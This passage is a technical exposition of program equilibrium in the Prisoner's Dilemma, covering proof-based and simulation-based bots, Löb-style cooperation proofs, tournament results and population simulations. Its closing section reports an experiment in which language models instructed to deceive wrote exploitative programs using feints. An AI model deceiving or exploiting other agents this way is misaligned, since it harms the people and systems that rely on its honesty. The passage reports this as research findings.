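Demski's proof applies to any system that satisfies his two assumptions. He left open whether a realistic theory of probability can satisfy them along with the other usual laws, because its sentences can refer to their own probabilities. The two assumptions alone are consistent, but only trivially, since giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies both. A logical inductor doesn't satisfy the first assumption at any finite time, because it needs time to raise a theorem's probability to 1.

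A follow-up from November 2023, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma*, claims to extend the result. Its author later added a note calling the framing "somewhat confused" and advising readers not to take it literally. *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles* proposes a cooperation rule in which each agent has its own threshold, but its author describes it as a draft that probably contains false claims. As of May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor’s Lemma* page still described the probabilistic version as only a possibility.

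In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), Demski still hoped that Payor's lemma would lead to more robust cooperation than Löb's theorem. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail just because the agents use formal systems of different strengths. But Critch's rule only works for a game in which somebody has already defined "cooperate", whereas an updateless agent has to work out from its payoffs which outcome to aim for. Demski sketched a procedure that would search for the best outcome an agent could bring about using the lemma, but he didn't yet know how to make it work with probabilities.

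## Proof-based and simulation-based programs matched against each other

Suppose two designers both want to reward cooperation. One submits DupocBot, the FairBot with a limit on proof length. The other submits ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Each program cooperates with its own copies, but that doesn't determine how they play against each other. Oesterheld worked out this match and several others in 2022.

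### DupocBot against ε-grounded FairBot

Let φ be the statement "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot on every random draw". We can ignore the limit on proof length for now.

1. PA ⊢ □φ → DupocBot cooperates, from DupocBot's code.
2. PA ⊢ DupocBot cooperates → φ. On some draws ε-grounded FairBot returns C without running anything, and on all others it copies DupocBot's C.
3. PA ⊢ □φ → φ, from lines 1 and 2.
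4. PA ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, so both programs get 2. This still holds with a large enough limit on proof length, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs only the implication in line 3.

The proof works for any ε, including 0, so DupocBot also cooperates with M, the program that always copies its opponent. DupocBot never runs its opponent, so there is no regress.

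The match can still be slow, because ε-grounded FairBot usually has to run DupocBot's whole proof search. If ε-grounded FairBot had a time limit shorter than that search and defected when time ran out, φ would be false and DupocBot would defect too.

Proofs in PA also have to cover a program that makes random choices. Oesterheld treats the random bits as an extra input, so a proof about every draw needs only two cases, one where the program stops at once and one where it runs its opponent.

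CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This statement follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, by the reasoning in line 2. CIMCIC therefore finds a proof without using Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate.

### Which pairs cooperate

Oesterheld's main theorem covers four programs: DupocBot, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot. Any two of them cooperate, including two copies of the same program. No opponent can get more than 2 against any of the four (with our payoffs, this requires ε ≤ 1/2), so every pair is also a program equilibrium.

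CliqueBot defects against all four because their texts differ from its own. The three proof-based programs then defect as well, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

Oesterheld's explanation for the successes is that playing ε-grounded FairBot is much like playing a copy of yourself, since it does whatever you do. This suggests that modal UDT, the proof-based updateless agent that never reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot, should do better here. The following argument, which is new and unpublished, confirms this for an agent that compares average payoffs and an ε below 1/2:

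1. PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1 + 2ε", both from ε-grounded FairBot's code.
2. The agent tests payoffs from best to worst. If it first found a proof that promised 3 for either action, or 2 for defecting, it would take that action and get something else. A sound PA has no such proof.
3. The agent therefore acts on "if I cooperate, I get 2". ε-grounded FairBot copies it, and both get 2.

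ε-grounded FairBot just runs the agent, so it doesn't need the proof of cooperation that FairBot looks for and can't find.

### PrudentBot and the small chance of cooperating

The original PrudentBot of Barasz and colleagues cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot on a fraction ε of draws, so it fails this test however small ε is. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the payoffs are the same as when ε-grounded FairBot plays DefectBot.

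Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least some threshold θ, and it still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself. If ε is 1/128, PA can prove that 127 of the 128 possible settings of the first seven random bits lead to defection against DefectBot, so the program passes the defection test whenever θ is at most 127/128. Only the cooperation test then remains, and the match goes the same way as the one with DupocBot.

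In general, the two programs cooperate if θ ≤ 1−ε. Oesterheld's statement of the result lists θ = 1−ε as a failure, but his proof and main theorem count it as a success. The proof is right, because the test accepts a probability equal to θ.

PrudentBot's designer doesn't know which ε the other designer will choose, but a threshold of 1/2 accepts every ε up to 1/2. CooperateBot still fails because it never defects against DefectBot. Lowering the threshold doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because the cooperation test hasn't changed. However, PrudentBot misses the payoff of 3 against some programs that often cooperate with DefectBot.

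A threshold can also prevent cooperation. The following comparison is new and unpublished. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. There is always some draw on which ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, so a CupodBot that needs proof of certain defection finds none. It therefore cooperates, and both programs get 2.

Now suppose that CupodBot defects if it proves that its opponent defects with probability at least 0.9. If it proved this about ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01, CupodBot would defect, and FairBot would then defect with probability 0.99. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it has a proof, and CupodBot defects.

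### When a simulation depends on a failed proof search

A program that simulates can also be too hard for a proof-based opponent to predict. Take the simulating version of PrudentBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent both on itself and on DefectBot. Call it S. Against FairBot, the outcome is mutual defection on most draws, by another new and unpublished argument:

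1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that S cooperates with it on every draw.
2. S does so only if FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA would therefore have to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
3. PA can't prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.
4. FairBot therefore defects. S finds this out by running it and defects too, except with probability ε.

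Giving FairBot a stronger formal system doesn't help, because it would then need that system to prove its own consistency.

The proof-based PrudentBot makes the same two checks, but it does cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot has to prove something different. PA can verify a successful proof search, so it can prove that *PA+1 proves* that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This is enough to predict the proof-based PrudentBot, but to predict S, PA would have to prove the defection itself.

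When proof length is limited, the corresponding obstacle is the bounded consistency problem. It also affects two matches in a published comparison of eight programs, some of which simulate while others search for proofs.

### Eight programs in one table

Duclaux and colleagues worked out every pairing among eight programs. CooperateBot and DefectBot always make the same move, while DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs. The other four simulate:

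- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with M.

The comparison covers only programs that make no random choices, so it excludes ε-grounded FairBot. The simulation-based programs it includes don't need randomness because they run the opponent only against simple fixed programs.

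Each cell shows the move of the program at the left of the row, for large enough proof limits:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
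| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **DupocBot** | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
| **CupodBot** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The asterisks mark the two moves that depend on the bounded consistency problem. DBot and EBot both cooperate with DupocBot because they run it against DefectBot and find that it defects. DupocBot can predict this only if a short enough proof shows that its own search fails. The table assumes that no such proof exists. If one does, both D*s become Cs.

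Of the eight pairings between a simulating program and a proof-searching one, four end in mutual cooperation, the two with OBot end in mutual defection, and the other two are the open cases. DupocBot can easily predict TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot runs DupocBot against CooperateBot, where DupocBot's proof search succeeds.

### Which mixtures are equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues used payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. They then listed every Nash equilibrium in which the players choose from the eight programs, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups:

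| Programs in use | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. To derive this bound, we check what would exploit the other two programs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Let c and t be their respective probabilities.

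1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two. To keep its payoff from exceeding 2, c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot. To keep its payoff from exceeding 2, 2c + 3t can be at most 2.
3. The largest total for c and t under both limits is 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot.

These fractions depend on the payoffs. If mutual defection paid 1, as in our game, DefectBot would profit as soon as c exceeded 1/2.

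They also depend on the two open matches. Duclaux and colleagues write that the fully cooperative group stays the same if DupocBot does cooperate with DBot and EBot, but their table implies that it shrinks. In one equilibrium on their list, a player chooses CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. If DupocBot cooperated with DBot, DBot would get 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from DupocBot, for an average of 8/3, so this mixture would no longer be an equilibrium, though DupocBot by itself still would be.

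### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them. DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share of at least 15%.

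If DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends, although DupocBot is very slowly becoming more common in them.

The results also depend on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One troll cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. When they also added CIMCIC and a similar program, the share returned to 100%, because the troll that defects against DupocBot cooperates with CIMCIC.

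Duclaux and colleagues also tested what happens when programs can't fully identify their opponents. Each program receives probabilities for which of the eight it is facing, and cooperates if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with is at least α. When the probabilities depend on how similarly the programs behave, and α is 0.5, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the probabilities remove 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent. This threshold rises to 48% at α = 0.8 and 100% at α = 1. Above each threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. These results assume that DupocBot defects against DBot and EBot. If it cooperates with them, there is no single threshold for each α.

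### Tournaments

People also submitted programs of their own choosing to a source-code tournament that Alex Mennen ran on LessWrong in 2013. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, includes a sample entry that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates. TitForTatBot follows the same rule, and Duclaux and colleagues took some of their other programs from the tournament's entries.

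According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, some of the 21 entries used fairly intricate strategies, but the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner was biased towards defecting.

This is consistent with the theorems. With our payoffs, a program that tosses a fair coin gets about 1.5 on average against ε-grounded FairBot, while one that always cooperates gets 2. A random program can win only if enough of the other entries fail to reward cooperation, so the result depends on which programs entered. A commenter under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* also pointed out that no program played its own copy, which is the case where FairBot's cooperation is easiest to prove.

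A second tournament in 2014 used the repeated game and let programs simulate each other before moving. *Followup to: Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* lists eleven entries, at least one of which used something close to tit for tat instead of simulation.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They first tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs from an existing library would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

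The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

Even 88% is far from proof. Unlike DupocBot, a program that relied on a language model's prediction could be exploited, because someone could write an opponent to mislead the model.

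In a second experiment, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two copies of the model each submitted a Python program to play ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They then read each other's code and rewrote their own, for a total of ten submissions each. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran this ten times for each pairing of three goals, and did the same with a second game about collecting coins on a grid:

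- Models told only to maximise their payoff wrote programs that mixed attempts at exploitation with defences against it.
- Models told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone mostly wrote defences. They were also the main ones to imitate their opponents directly.
- Models told to use deception where it helped made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints. They still didn't score much higher than their opponents.

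These programs inspect their opponent's code, but they can also respond to its moves over ten rounds. Their cooperation here is therefore weaker evidence about the one-shot game, where a program must decide before seeing any of its opponent's moves. The experiment also used only one model, and a different model might write programs that exploit these.
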